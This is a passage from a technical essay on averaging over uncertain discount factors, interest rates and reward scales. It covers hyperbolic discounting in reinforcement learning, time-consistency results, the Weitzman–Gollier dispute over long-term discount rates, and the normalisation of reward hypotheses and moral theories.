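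| Take 0.9 now | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Continue, then take 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Continue, then wait for 2.5 | 0.078 | 1.476 | 0.777 |
| Continue, then make the better choice for that factor | 0.5 | 1.476 | 0.988 |

The averaged-value rule uses the bottom row, so it scores continuing at 0.988 and the agent continues. But the best single plan after continuing is to wait for the 2.5, which is worth only 0.777, so the agent should take the 0.9. This is the same error as in the fork, although here the agent knows every reward exactly.

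An agent using the average factor of 0.7 would also take the 0.9, but it would value waiting for the 2.5 at only 0.42. If the sure reward were 0.75 instead of 0.9, this agent would still take it, although continuing and then waiting is worth more.

### Whether the passage of time is evidence

Now suppose that the sure reward is not available and the agent has to continue. From the start, the plan to wait for the 2.5 is better than the plan to take the 1, by 0.777 to 0.7. At step 1 the agent faces the choice itself. If it still gives the two factors equal probability and now measures delays from step 1, the values are:

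| Valued at step 1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for 2.5 | 0.156 | 1.640 | 0.898 |

The agent now prefers to take the 1, so it abandons its plan. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal. The better choice under each factor is the same as before, but measuring delays from one step later divides every value by the discount factor. This doubles the values under 0.5 but raises those under 0.9 by only 11%, so the lower factor has more influence on the average than it had at the start.

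Whether the agent should change its mind depends on what the discount factor represents. Suppose it is the probability of surviving each step. An agent that reaches step 1 has then learned something, because survival had a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and only 0.5 under the other. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of 0.9 from one half to 9/14, or about 64%. Waiting for the 2.5 is now worth

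$$2.5 \times \Big(\tfrac{5}{14}\times 0.5^4 + \tfrac{9}{14}\times 0.9^4\Big) \approx 1.11,$$

which is more than 1, so the agent keeps to its plan.

This is true in general. Surviving $s$ steps multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by $\gamma_i^s$, which exactly cancels the change of scale. A reward a further $u$ steps away then has a weight of

$$\frac{\sum_i b_i \gamma_i^s\, \gamma_i^u}{\sum_i b_i \gamma_i^s} = \frac{d(s+u)}{d(s)}.$$

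The remaining weights have all grown by the same factor, $1/d(s)$, so the ranking of plans hasn't changed. The agent's beliefs change, but it can allow for this in advance, because it will face the later choice only if it has survived. If it receives no other evidence, the plan that is best at the start is also the Bayes-optimal policy.

Suppose instead that the agent is certain to survive but doesn't know how much it ought to value the future. Reaching step 1 gives it no evidence about which discount factor is correct, because it would reach step 1 either way. The two factors remain equally likely, and the agent has to decide whether to measure delays from the start or from the present. It keeps to its plan if it measures from the start, but takes the reward of 1 if it measures from the present.

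This difference limits what Sozou's derivation can explain about people. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a common pattern in which someone prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow. Suppose the person has an exponential prior over the daily hazard rate, with a mean of 0.2. At the start, the later payment is worth \$15.28 and the earlier one \$14.29, so the person prefers the later one. On day 30, someone who hasn't updated the prior values \$110 tomorrow at \$91.67 and takes the \$100.

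But if the offer has survived for 30 days, it is probably safer than it first seemed. The posterior is still exponential, with a mean of $0.2/(1 + 0.2\times 30)$, or about 0.029, and \$110 tomorrow is now worth about \$107. An uncertain hazard rate can explain why a person discounts hyperbolically at the start, but not why someone who learns from survival would then abandon the plan.

### Learning a value for each discount factor

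Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a constant discount factor, because they estimate the value of a state from the value of the next one. Fedus and colleagues looked for a way to use these algorithms with hyperbolic discounting. Their main lemma says that if the discount weights are a weighted average of powers, $d(t) = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\gamma^t\, d\gamma$, then for any fixed policy

$$Q^{\pi}_d(s,a) = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\, Q^{\pi}_\gamma(s,a)\, d\gamma.$$

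Here $Q^{\pi}_\gamma(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, with discount factor $\gamma$. For hyperbolic discounting, $w(\gamma) = \frac{1}{k}\gamma^{1/k-1}$. The proof swaps the sum over time and the integral over discount factors, as in the two-factor calculation.

The paper's algorithm learns a separate set of values for each of several discount factors. A single neural network processes the agent's observations, and a small output layer, called a head, estimates the values for each factor. For each action, the agent adds up the estimates using the weights from the lemma. It then takes the action with the highest total.

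The lemma requires every head to evaluate the same policy. Fedus and colleagues describe the heads as using standard Q-learning, in which an agent updates its estimate for an action by assuming it will take the best action next. But the best next action can depend on the discount factor, and neither the paper nor any of its appendices specifies whether each head uses its own best action or all the heads share one.

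This matters whenever there is a later choice. If each head uses its own best action, the heads learn optimal values and their weighted sum is the averaged-value rule, under which continuing scores 0.988 in the two-factor example. If the heads all use the action with the highest total, the lemma applies. Laroche and colleagues proposed this shared action as a fix for agents that add up the values of separate tasks.

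Fedus and colleagues first tested their method in Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to follow. Path $i$ has length $i^2$ and a reward of $i$, so the more rewarding paths are longer and therefore more dangerous. The hazard rate for each attempt was drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. Their agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor.

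Under hyperbolic discounting, one discount factor isn't enough to value every path correctly. Path $i$ is worth $i/(1+0.05\,i^2)$, so paths 4 and 5 are equally good at 2.22. An agent with a discount factor of 0.975 correctly chooses path 4, but values it at 2.67. It would value a path with a reward of 10 at only 0.80 instead of 1.67.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on having roughly the right prior. Its error rose to 0.493 when it assumed a mean hazard rate of 0.1, and to 0.814 when it assumed 0.025. When the true hazard rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 for a constant discount factor of 0.975. The agent makes no further choices in Pathworld after the first, so the results don't show what happens when the heads disagree about the next action.

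In the second test, on Atari video games, the hyperbolic agent scored higher than Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned values for several discount factors and acted on only one of them did almost as well. Fedus and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from learning to predict rewards over several time spans, which seems to help the network represent the game. The experiment is therefore not evidence that hyperbolic discounting leads to better decisions in these games.

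### Why the policy has to depend on time

Schultheis and colleagues criticised this method for using values and policies that don't change with time. In the two-factor example, suppose the discount factor is a survival probability and the agent starts at the choice between 1 at once and 2.5 four steps later. It should take the 1, because waiting is worth 0.898. If it reaches the same choice after surviving one step, it should wait, because waiting is then worth 1.11. A policy that depends only on the state chooses the same action in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

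Schultheis and colleagues instead define the value of a state at a particular time. At time $t$, they weight a reward at a later time $\tau$ by $S(\tau)/S(t)$, the probability of surviving until $\tau$ for an agent that has already survived until $t$. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use a version with separate steps:

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{d(t+1)}{d(t)}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a')\Big].$$

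This is an ordinary Bellman equation, except that the discount factor changes from step to step. In the example, waiting is worth 1.11 at step 1 and the factor for the first step is 0.7, so continuing is worth $0.7 \times 1.11$, or 0.777. The agent no longer needs a separate set of values for each discount factor, but it needs to know the time.

Moghimi and colleagues still learn several sets of values in their Atari experiments, one per head, because this helps the network. All the heads learn from one shared best action, and at step $t$ the agent weights each head in proportion to $w_i\gamma_i^t$. These are the weights Bayes' theorem gives after $t$ steps of survival. The table compares three ways of combining two heads in the example.

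| How the heads learn | Value assigned to continuing |
|---|---|
| Each head uses its own best next action | 0.988 |
| Shared next action, equal weights at every step | 0.7 |
| Shared next action, weights that change with time | 0.777 |

The second method values continuing at 0.7 because it predicts that the agent will take the 1 at step 1. This prediction is correct for an agent that keeps using equal weights, but such an agent gets 0.077 less than one that waits.

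Moghimi and colleagues trained agents on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. The agent with time-dependent weights scored higher than the one with fixed weights in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. However, the agent with time-dependent weights also received the time as an input, which could help on its own. When the agent with fixed weights received the time too, the agent with time-dependent weights still scored higher in 33 games, but the median improvement fell to 8%.

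The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the changing weights contribute. Even this figure may partly reflect greater patience, since the weights shift towards the highest discount factor during the game. An agent that always acted on the highest factor scored lower than the time-dependent agent in 36 games, but it didn't receive the time, so the comparison doesn't show whether patience accounts for part of the figure.

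### Which discounting keeps plans stable

Lattimore and Hutter found the exact condition under which an agent never changes its plans. They let the discount weights depend on the agent's age, and write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. Numbering the steps from 1, they prove that its plans are stable in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

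$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The agent can multiply all its future weights by the same positive number, because this multiplies the value of every plan by that number and so doesn't change which is best. But it has to keep the ratios between the weights. If the ratio between the weights for two dates changes, we can choose a reward for each date so that the agent slightly prefers one reward at first and the other later.

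In the two-factor example, a reward at step 5 initially has 0.444 times the weight of a reward at step 1. If the agent reaches step 1 and gives the two factors equal weight again, this relative weight falls to 0.359, so its preference can reverse. If the agent instead updates on having survived to step 1, the relative weight stays at 0.444.

If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, as they do when an agent always measures delays from the present, only a constant discount factor satisfies the condition. Lattimore and Hutter credit this special case to Strotz (1955). So for any agent that averages two different positive discount factors in this way, there is some environment in which it abandons its plan.

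Inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop at any time for a reward that is 1/2 at first, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 after that, and so on. The agent counts only rewards in the current step and the next, and it weights them equally. It always prefers to continue for one more step and then stop, so it never stops, and it earns nothing. However, Lattimore and Hutter prove that small inconsistencies lead to small losses. Judged by its original weights, the agent loses at most roughly the total change in its weights from one step to the next, so rounding errors in a constant discount factor do little harm.

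An agent might also know that it will change its mind. Suppose the sure reward in the two-factor example is 0.75 and the agent will give the factors equal weight at every step. If it doesn't foresee the reversal, it continues, planning to wait for the 2.5, but then takes the 1, which is worth 0.7 at the start. If it foresees the reversal, it takes the 0.75. If it can commit to waiting, it continues and gets the 2.5, which is worth 0.777 at the start.

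*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that foresee such changes, in a model where the discount factor varies over time. It treats the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, who chooses the best action given what the later players will do. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that such a game always has an equilibrium. Gan and colleagues prove that finding one is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. MDPs with a constant discount factor can be solved in polynomial time.

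These changes of mind also make it harder to learn a reward function from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on these three steps, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising has a weight of 1 and enjoying the benefits 1/2, so the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$ and the person goes home.

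The optimal policy for this person depends on whether we judge from home or from the gym. Skalse and Abate prove that such a person's behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. An agent that learns from human behaviour may therefore remain uncertain about the reward however much it observes.

### Combining people with different discount factors

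The same calculation applies when the two discount factors belong to different people. Suppose one person has a factor of 0.5, another has 0.9, and a planner who weights them equally must choose one plan for both. At the start, the planner prefers to wait for the 2.5, but if the planner applies equal weights again at step 1, the planner prefers to take the 1.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this is a general problem for people who share a stream of consumption. If their time preferences differ at all, any Pareto-efficient method of combining their preferences must be inconsistent over time, unless it follows one person's preferences alone. A method is Pareto-efficient if it never passes over a plan that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Adding up everyone's utilities leads to a present bias, as in the two-person example. In Jackson and Yariv's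 experiments, where participants acted as social planners, three quarters showed a present bias and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

Millner and Heal object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this result depends on applying the same rule anew each period. A planner who drops that requirement can be consistent, for instance by always measuring delays from the original start. In the two-person example, this amounts to giving the impatient person a weight of 5/14 and the patient person 9/14 at step 1, the same weights that Bayes' theorem gives to the two survival probabilities.

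But the justification for those weights depends on what the discount factor represents. After ten steps, the weight on the factor of 0.5 has fallen from one half to about 0.3%. If 0.5 was a possible survival probability, this is reasonable, because an agent with those odds would almost certainly not have survived ten steps. If 0.5 is a person's discount factor, the passage of ten steps is no reason to give that person's preferences less weight. Millner and Heal argue that we can't determine from people's own choices whether a planner should keep its original plan or apply the same rule in every period. An agent that is certain to survive but unsure how much to value the future has to make the same choice.

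## The Weitzman–Gollier dispute over uncertain interest rates

A discount factor can also depend on an interest rate. A government that compares a cost today with a benefit in a century usually discounts the benefit, because it could instead invest the money and earn interest. Nobody knows what the interest rate will be over such a long period. The economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier each averaged over the possible rates but reached opposite conclusions about how much the distant future should count.

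### Present values and future values

Suppose the interest rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. A government can spend \$50 now on a project that is certain to produce a \$1,000 benefit in 100 years. Interest compounds continuously, so a dollar invested at rate $r$ grows to $e^{rt}$ dollars after $t$ years.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, averages present values. If the rate is 1%, the benefit is worth \$368 today, and if the rate is 5%, it is worth \$6.74. The average is \$187, which is more than \$50, so the government should go ahead. The single interest rate that would give the same present value is

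$$-\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{e^{-1}+e^{-5}}{2} \approx 1.7\%.$$

Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value*, which a journal published in 2004, averages future values instead. If the government invests the \$50 at the market rate, it will have \$136 after 100 years at 1%, or \$7,421 at 5%. The average is \$3,778, which is more than \$1,000, so the government should reject the project. The equivalent rate is now

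$$\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{e^{1}+e^{5}}{2} \approx 4.3\%.$$

The longer the delay, the further apart the two equivalent rates are:

| Delay | Averaging present values | Averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2.13% | 3.87% |
| 100 years | 1.67% | 4.33% |
| 200 years | 1.35% | 4.65% |
| 500 years | 1.14% | 4.86% |

Both rates are close to 3% for short delays. Weitzman's then falls towards the lowest possible rate, and Gollier's rises towards the highest.

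Weitzman's rate falls, as it did with two possible discount factors, because at long delays almost all of the average present value comes from the scenario that discounts least. After 100 years, the 5% scenario contributes only 1.8% of that average, so the discount rate from that year to the next is 1.07%. The average rate over the whole century is higher because it includes the early years. Gollier's rate rises because compound interest makes the future value in the 5% scenario so large that it makes up almost all of the average.

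### Why the two averages disagree

If the government knew the interest rate, the two methods would agree. At 1% the project is better than the market, and at 5% it is worse, whether we measure value in today's dollars or in dollars 100 years from now. The methods differ only in how much each scenario contributes to the average.

Let $X = e^{rt}$ be the amount to which a dollar grows. Weitzman discounts by the average of the reciprocal, $\mathbb{E}[1/X]$, and Gollier by the reciprocal of the average, $1/\mathbb{E}[X]$. The function $1/x$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

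$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{X}\Big] \ge \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[X]},$$

with equality only if the rate is certain. In the example the two sides are 0.187 and 0.013. Converting the project's net gain from today's dollars into future dollars multiplies it by 2.7 in the 1% scenario and by 148 in the 5% scenario. This doesn't change whether the project is worthwhile in either scenario, but it gives the 5% scenario far more influence on the average.

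Both methods score the same fixed investment in every scenario and average the scores before choosing, but they average in different units. The averaged-value rule, as applied in the fork, instead takes the maximum in each scenario and then averages.

We can separate the two effects by supposing that the government could learn the rate just before deciding. It would then choose the project only at 1%. Its expected gain over investing in the market would rise from \$137 to \$159 in today's dollars, or from zero to \$432 in future dollars. The change of order raises the expected gain in either unit, and the decisions are the same in both. Gollier notes that if the rate will become known fairly soon, the calculation should include the value of waiting.

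In *Discounting in an Uncertain World*, Buchholz (2014) traces the discrepancy to a 1975 paper by Pazner and Razin and argues that the two averages measure different things. Gollier's is the amount we must invest now to have \$1,000 on average in a century, which is about \$13. Weitzman's is the average amount we must invest, once we know the rate, to have exactly \$1,000. The required investment is \$368 or \$6.74, depending on the rate, so the average is \$187. The future generation bears the risk under the first plan, since today's cost is fixed, while the present generation bears it under the second, since the future payoff is guaranteed.

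Gollier had already pointed out this difference in his original paper, and added that he thought "we are both wrong" because neither method was based on anyone's preferences. Someone could just as arbitrarily average the interest rates and use 3% for every delay.

### Weighting by marginal utility

In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009, published in 2010), Gollier and Weitzman reconciled the two methods by adding preferences. Their argument uses marginal utility, the gain in wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, which is smaller for someone who already consumes a lot.

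Just before date 0, the agent decides whether to accept a small project. At date 0 it learns the interest rate, which never changes. It then chooses the best amounts to consume and save at every date, given that rate.

Let $m_{0,i}$ and $m_{t,i}$ be the agent's marginal utility at dates 0 and $t$ if the rate is $r_i$. By consuming one unit less at date 0, the agent could consume $e^{r_i t}$ units more at date $t$. If its consumption plan is already optimal, a small shift of this kind can't make it better off, so

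$$m_{0,i} = e^{r_i t}\, m_{t,i}.$$

Now suppose the project has a cost $c$ at date 0 and a certain benefit $b$ at date $t$. With probability $p_i$ for each rate, the project raises expected utility if

$$b\sum_i p_i\, m_{t,i} \;\ge\; c\sum_i p_i\, m_{0,i}.$$

We can use the first equation to eliminate either marginal utility from the second. Eliminating $m_{t,i}$ gives Weitzman's method with adjusted weights:

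$$b\sum_i w_i\, e^{-r_i t} \ge c, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i\, m_{0,i}}{\sum_j p_j\, m_{0,j}}.$$

Eliminating $m_{0,i}$ gives Gollier's method with different weights:

$$b \ge c\sum_i v_i\, e^{r_i t}, \qquad v_i = \frac{p_i\, m_{t,i}}{\sum_j p_j\, m_{t,j}}.$$

These are two ways of writing the same inequality, so they always lead to the same decision and the same equivalent rate.

The calculation is simplest if utility is the logarithm of consumption. The agent then consumes the same amount at date 0 whatever the rate, so Weitzman's weights are just the original probabilities, one half each, and the equivalent rate over 100 years is 1.7%. By year 100, however, the agent consumes about 55 times as much in the 5% scenario as in the 1% scenario, so another dollar is worth only one fifty-fifth as much to it. Gollier's weights are therefore 98.2% on the 1% scenario and 1.8% on the 5% scenario. The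 weighted average of the growth factors is

$$0.982 \times 2.72 + 0.018 \times 148.4 \approx 5.34,$$

and its reciprocal is 0.187, exactly as in Weitzman's method. The \$7,421 from the market no longer dominates, because the people who would receive it would already be rich.

The common rate falls towards the lowest possible rate as the delay grows, as Weitzman claimed. Weitzman's weights depend on marginal utility at date 0 and are the same for every delay, so the lowest rate eventually dominates the average discount factor. Gollier's weights shift towards the low-rate scenario as the delay grows, which offsets the rapid growth in the high-rate scenario.

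Gollier (2009) proves in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* that Weitzman's original formula gives the correct rate only for logarithmic utility. The correct rate is even lower than Weitzman's if marginal utility falls faster as consumption rises than it does under logarithmic utility, and higher if it falls more slowly.

The reconciliation averages optimal values, since the agent has a separate optimal consumption plan for each possible interest rate. As in the fork with a reliable signpost, this is legitimate because the agent learns the truth before its next decision.

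### How long the rate lasts

The gap between the original methods depends almost entirely on the assumption that the rate is permanent. If each year's rate were instead 1% or 5% with equal probability, independently of the others, averaging present values would give a rate of 2.98% and averaging future values would give 3.02%, whatever the delay. High and low years largely cancel out over a century, whereas a permanently high or low rate compounds every year.

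Gollier proves a matching result for the correct discount rate, which should be the same for every delay if yearly returns are independent and normally distributed and the agent's relative risk aversion is constant. Weitzman replies to doubts about persistence that even if interest rates always return to some long-run average, we don't know that average, and our uncertainty about it doesn't cancel out. He also acknowledges that if low rates last for a very long time but not forever, his conclusion applies to distant centuries but not to distant millennia.

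Both authors also assume the project is small compared with the economy. A project large enough to change how rich future people are would change the marginal utilities used to evaluate it.

### Objections to the reconciliation

Szekeres (2016), in *Testing Gollier and Weitzman's Solution of the "Weitzman-Gollier Puzzle"*, objects that the original puzzle was about risk-neutral agents. Their marginal utility is constant, so the equation $m_{0,i} = e^{r_i t} m_{t,i}$ can't hold at interest rates of both 1% and 5%. He is right that Gollier and Weitzman's reconciliation doesn't cover this case.

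He goes further and argues that Gollier's rising rate is the correct one for a risk-neutral agent, because the present value of \$1,000 should be the amount that would grow to \$1,000 on average, and \$187 invested in the market would grow to about \$14,150 on average. This argument is decisive for someone who wants as many dollars as possible in year 100. But someone who only wants money now could accept the project, wait for the rate to become known, and sell the right to the future \$1,000 for \$368 or \$6.74, an expected price of \$187. Risk neutrality therefore doesn't settle the dispute until we specify whether the agent is risk-neutral about dollars now or dollars in year 100.

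Szekeres also tested the assumption that the agent learns the interest rate before deciding how much to save. In his example, which uses the same rates of 1% and 5%, the risk-averse agent's equivalent rate over 100 years was 2.18% if it learned the rate first and 2.65% if it had to decide first. When the agent had to decide first, the equivalent rate still fell from 3.13% over 50 years to 1.85% over 500, so the decline in this example doesn't depend on early knowledge.

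His last point is that if a project is as risky as the market and does well at the same times, its expected return has to match the market's, which rises with the delay. This is correct, but Gollier and Weitzman were discounting a benefit of known size.

Buchholz calls the adjusted weights "ad hoc". Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, similarly complains that time-varying weights could support almost any discounting formula. That would be a serious problem if Gollier and Weitzman could choose the weights freely, but the weights follow from maximising expected utility. Nor are the weights new beliefs about interest rates, since the probabilities stay at one half.

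Buchholz prefers a more direct argument for declining rates. Suppose an agent invests money now and consumes only the proceeds in year 100. The certain interest rate it would accept in place of the uncertain one depends on its relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If relative risk aversion is 0, the rate is Gollier's 4.3%. If it is 1, the rate is 3% for every delay, and if it is 2, the rate is exactly Weitzman's 1.7%. In this model the rate declines with delay only if relative risk aversion exceeds 1, so the decline depends on the agent's preferences as well as on the uncertainty.

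Traeger separates two kinds of uncertainty. If the economy's long-run growth is uncertain, a guaranteed benefit is especially valuable in the scenarios where people turn out to be poor, which justifies a falling discount rate. If a project's own return is uncertain and persistent, its expected payoff grows at an increasing rate, so a guaranteed alternative has to offer a rising return to match it. Gollier's rising rate is therefore the return that a safe substitute must offer, not the rate for discounting a safe benefit. Both effects make long-term investment more attractive, and they can occur together. The second effect disappears if the project's return moves exactly with the market's.

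### Declining official discount rates

Britain and France adopted declining discount rates while this debate was going on, and Traeger credits reasoning based on Weitzman's work for both decisions. Britain introduced its declining schedule in 2003. Gollier reports that since 2005 French public institutions have had to use 4% for the first thirty years and 2% for longer periods. *Discounting the Distant Future* had already estimated the effect in a 2000 working paper, using two centuries of American interest rates. It found that uncertain and persistent rates justify discounting the distant future at less than the current rate.

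The British rules are in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluating public spending. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, accompanying the February 2026 edition, sets the short-term rate at 3.5% after inflation. In June 2026 an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), recommended that rates still decline over time, but start lower and fall less steeply. For standard projects, it proposed 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75, and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Under this schedule, £1,000 in 100 years is worth about £78 today, compared with £52 at a constant 3%.

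Freeman and Groom describe the theory behind declining rates as robust, but base their schedule on uncertainty about economic growth rather than an average of possible interest rates. They criticise the existing schedule for relying on old models and historical American interest rates. They found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption growth from 1830 to 2025 were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. Only the possibility of a lasting slowdown in growth produced a substantial decline, of about 0.75 percentage points over 100 years. Many of the people they surveyed expect such a slowdown, with consumption growth falling from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century.

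For benefits more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend no standard rate, because tiny changes in the assumptions have enormous effects on the result. They would have officials directly analyse how such a project affects the welfare of the people alive at each time.

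## Whether the hypotheses share units, and whether risk matters

Weitzman and Gollier disagreed because one averaged in today's dollars and the other in future dollars. They could at least use the interest rate in each scenario to convert between the two. There may be no way to convert between the units of two hypotheses about a reward function, yet both the mean-reward rule and the averaged-value rule add the hypotheses' numbers together.

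### One hypothesis multiplied by ten

As in the fork, multiplying every reward under hypothesis 1 by ten changes the one-step choice between a sure 0.6 and two gambles. The average rewards become 3.3 for the sure option, 5 for left and 0.5 for right, so both rules choose left. The choice is the same for any multiplier above 1.5.

If $c_i$ is the multiplier for hypothesis $R_i$, both rules depend only on the products $b_i c_i$. Multiplying the rewards under hypothesis 1 by ten therefore has the same effect as raising its probability from one half to 10/11. Estimating the posterior carefully doesn't help if the units are arbitrary.

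### What behaviour reveals about scale

Multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies the value of every policy by ten, so the best policy stays the best. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what a learner could infer about a reward function from unlimited amounts of different kinds of data. Even with unlimited data, neither optimal behaviour nor a person's preferences between lotteries over outcomes determines the function's scale.

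An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward function than one who always acts optimally. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*}$, so the more value a mistake loses, the less often the expert makes it. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of behaviour determines the reward function's scale if the learner knows $\alpha$. For the same reason, comparisons from a person who errs in this way reveal more than comparisons from someone who never errs.

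But the expert's behaviour alone doesn't determine $\alpha$, because an expert with ten times the reward and a tenth of the $\alpha$ behaves identically. Using the same $\alpha$ for every hypothesis sets a common unit, which is the difference in value that multiplies the odds of a choice by $e^{\alpha}$. This is reasonable if we have independent evidence of how careful the expert is, and otherwise it is a convention.

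Other researchers fix the scale directly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, make each reward function's values sum to 1 across the states, which separates its scale from $\alpha$. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward as a weighted sum of features and make the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. Under this convention, someone who cares about only one feature gives it twice the weight that someone who cares equally about two features gives each of them, a ratio that nothing in the data supports.

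### When a constant matters

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if the problem lasts forever or for a fixed number of steps, because every policy collects the same extra amount. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this for the endless case by showing that adding $(1-\gamma)c$ to each reward raises the value of every state and action by $c$, so no comparison between actions changes.

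A constant shift in the rewards can still make the values harder to learn in practice, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard learning methods for problems that never end perform much worse after such a shift, while methods that subtract the average reward are unaffected.

The constant does change the best policy if the agent can end the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual convention, which treats the end as a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. A constant added to every earlier step then rewards the agent for continuing if it is positive, and penalises it if it is negative. If each action in the fork earns an extra 1, the sure payoff is worth 1.6, while walking and then turning is worth 2.35 on average because the agent collects the extra reward twice, so the mean-reward agent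 now walks. If each action instead earns an extra −0.5, even an agent that knows which turn pays should take the sure payoff, which is worth 0.1, because walking and then turning is worth −0.05.

A learner may be unable to tell these cases apart. If people compare pieces of behaviour of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes both totals by the same amount and doesn't affect their answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests including the time after an episode ends in the data, as an endless stay in a state with a reward of 0, which gives the learner a fixed zero point.

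### Ways to set the scale

If the hypotheses have no common unit, we can rescale each one using its own values. One method equalises the range, so that the difference between the best and worst options is the same under every hypothesis. Another equalises the variance across all the options. A third equalises the difference between the optimal value and the value of some baseline, such as choosing at random.

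These methods all undo a multiplication by ten, but they can disagree with one another. Suppose there are ten options. Hypothesis 1 has a probability of 60%, and under it five options are worth 1, including A but not B, and the rest are worth 0. Under hypothesis 2, only B is worth 1. After rescaling, the averages are:

| Method | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| Equal variance | 1.2 | 1.33 | B |
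| Equal distance from a random choice to the best | 1.2 | 0.44 | A |

Equal variance gives hypothesis 2 more influence than equal range does, because most options score the same under that hypothesis. The third method gives hypothesis 2 less influence than equal range does, because a random choice loses 0.9 on average under hypothesis 2 but only 0.5 under hypothesis 1.

The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* interprets the distance in the third method as the amount an agent would give up to learn its own utility function if it would otherwise choose at random. This resembles the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), except that EVPI compares the optimal value with the value of the best uninformed policy instead of a random one.

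The third method also brings the optimal values into the mean-reward calculation. If $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, the agent maximises

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i}{V^*_{R_i}(s) - V^{\pi_0}_{R_i}(s)}\, V^{\pi}_{R_i}(s).$$

The optimal values affect only the weights, and the agent still has to follow one policy under every hypothesis, so this method avoids the error in the fork. But the agent has to solve the problem once for each hypothesis before it can average the rewards, which removes the mean-reward rule's main computational advantage. A hypothesis also gets a very large weight if the baseline is nearly optimal under it, so it can dominate the choice even when almost nothing is at stake.

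Rescaling is a mistake when the hypotheses already share a unit. Steimle's two models of heart disease both measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, but one predicted much larger benefits from treatment than the other. Giving them equal ranges would have discarded that difference.

### The same problem between moral theories

This difficulty also arises in moral philosophy, when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) take as their default that such a person should maximise expected choice-worthiness, the average of how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by credence. If a theory ranks all options and lotteries consistently, its ranking determines the ratios between differences in choice-worthiness, but not the unit or zero point. These rankings therefore let us compare differences within a theory but not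 between theories.

One remedy is to find something on which the theories agree. Utilitarianism counts every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for the worse off. But both hold that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one person might serve as a common unit.

MacAskill and colleagues show that this fails, because the exchange rate between prioritarian and utilitarian units depends on whose life we use to set it. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's lifetime wellbeing, measured in years. If they are 16, saving one of them is worth $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, the prioritarian's gain is $\sqrt{73}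 - \sqrt{64}$, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

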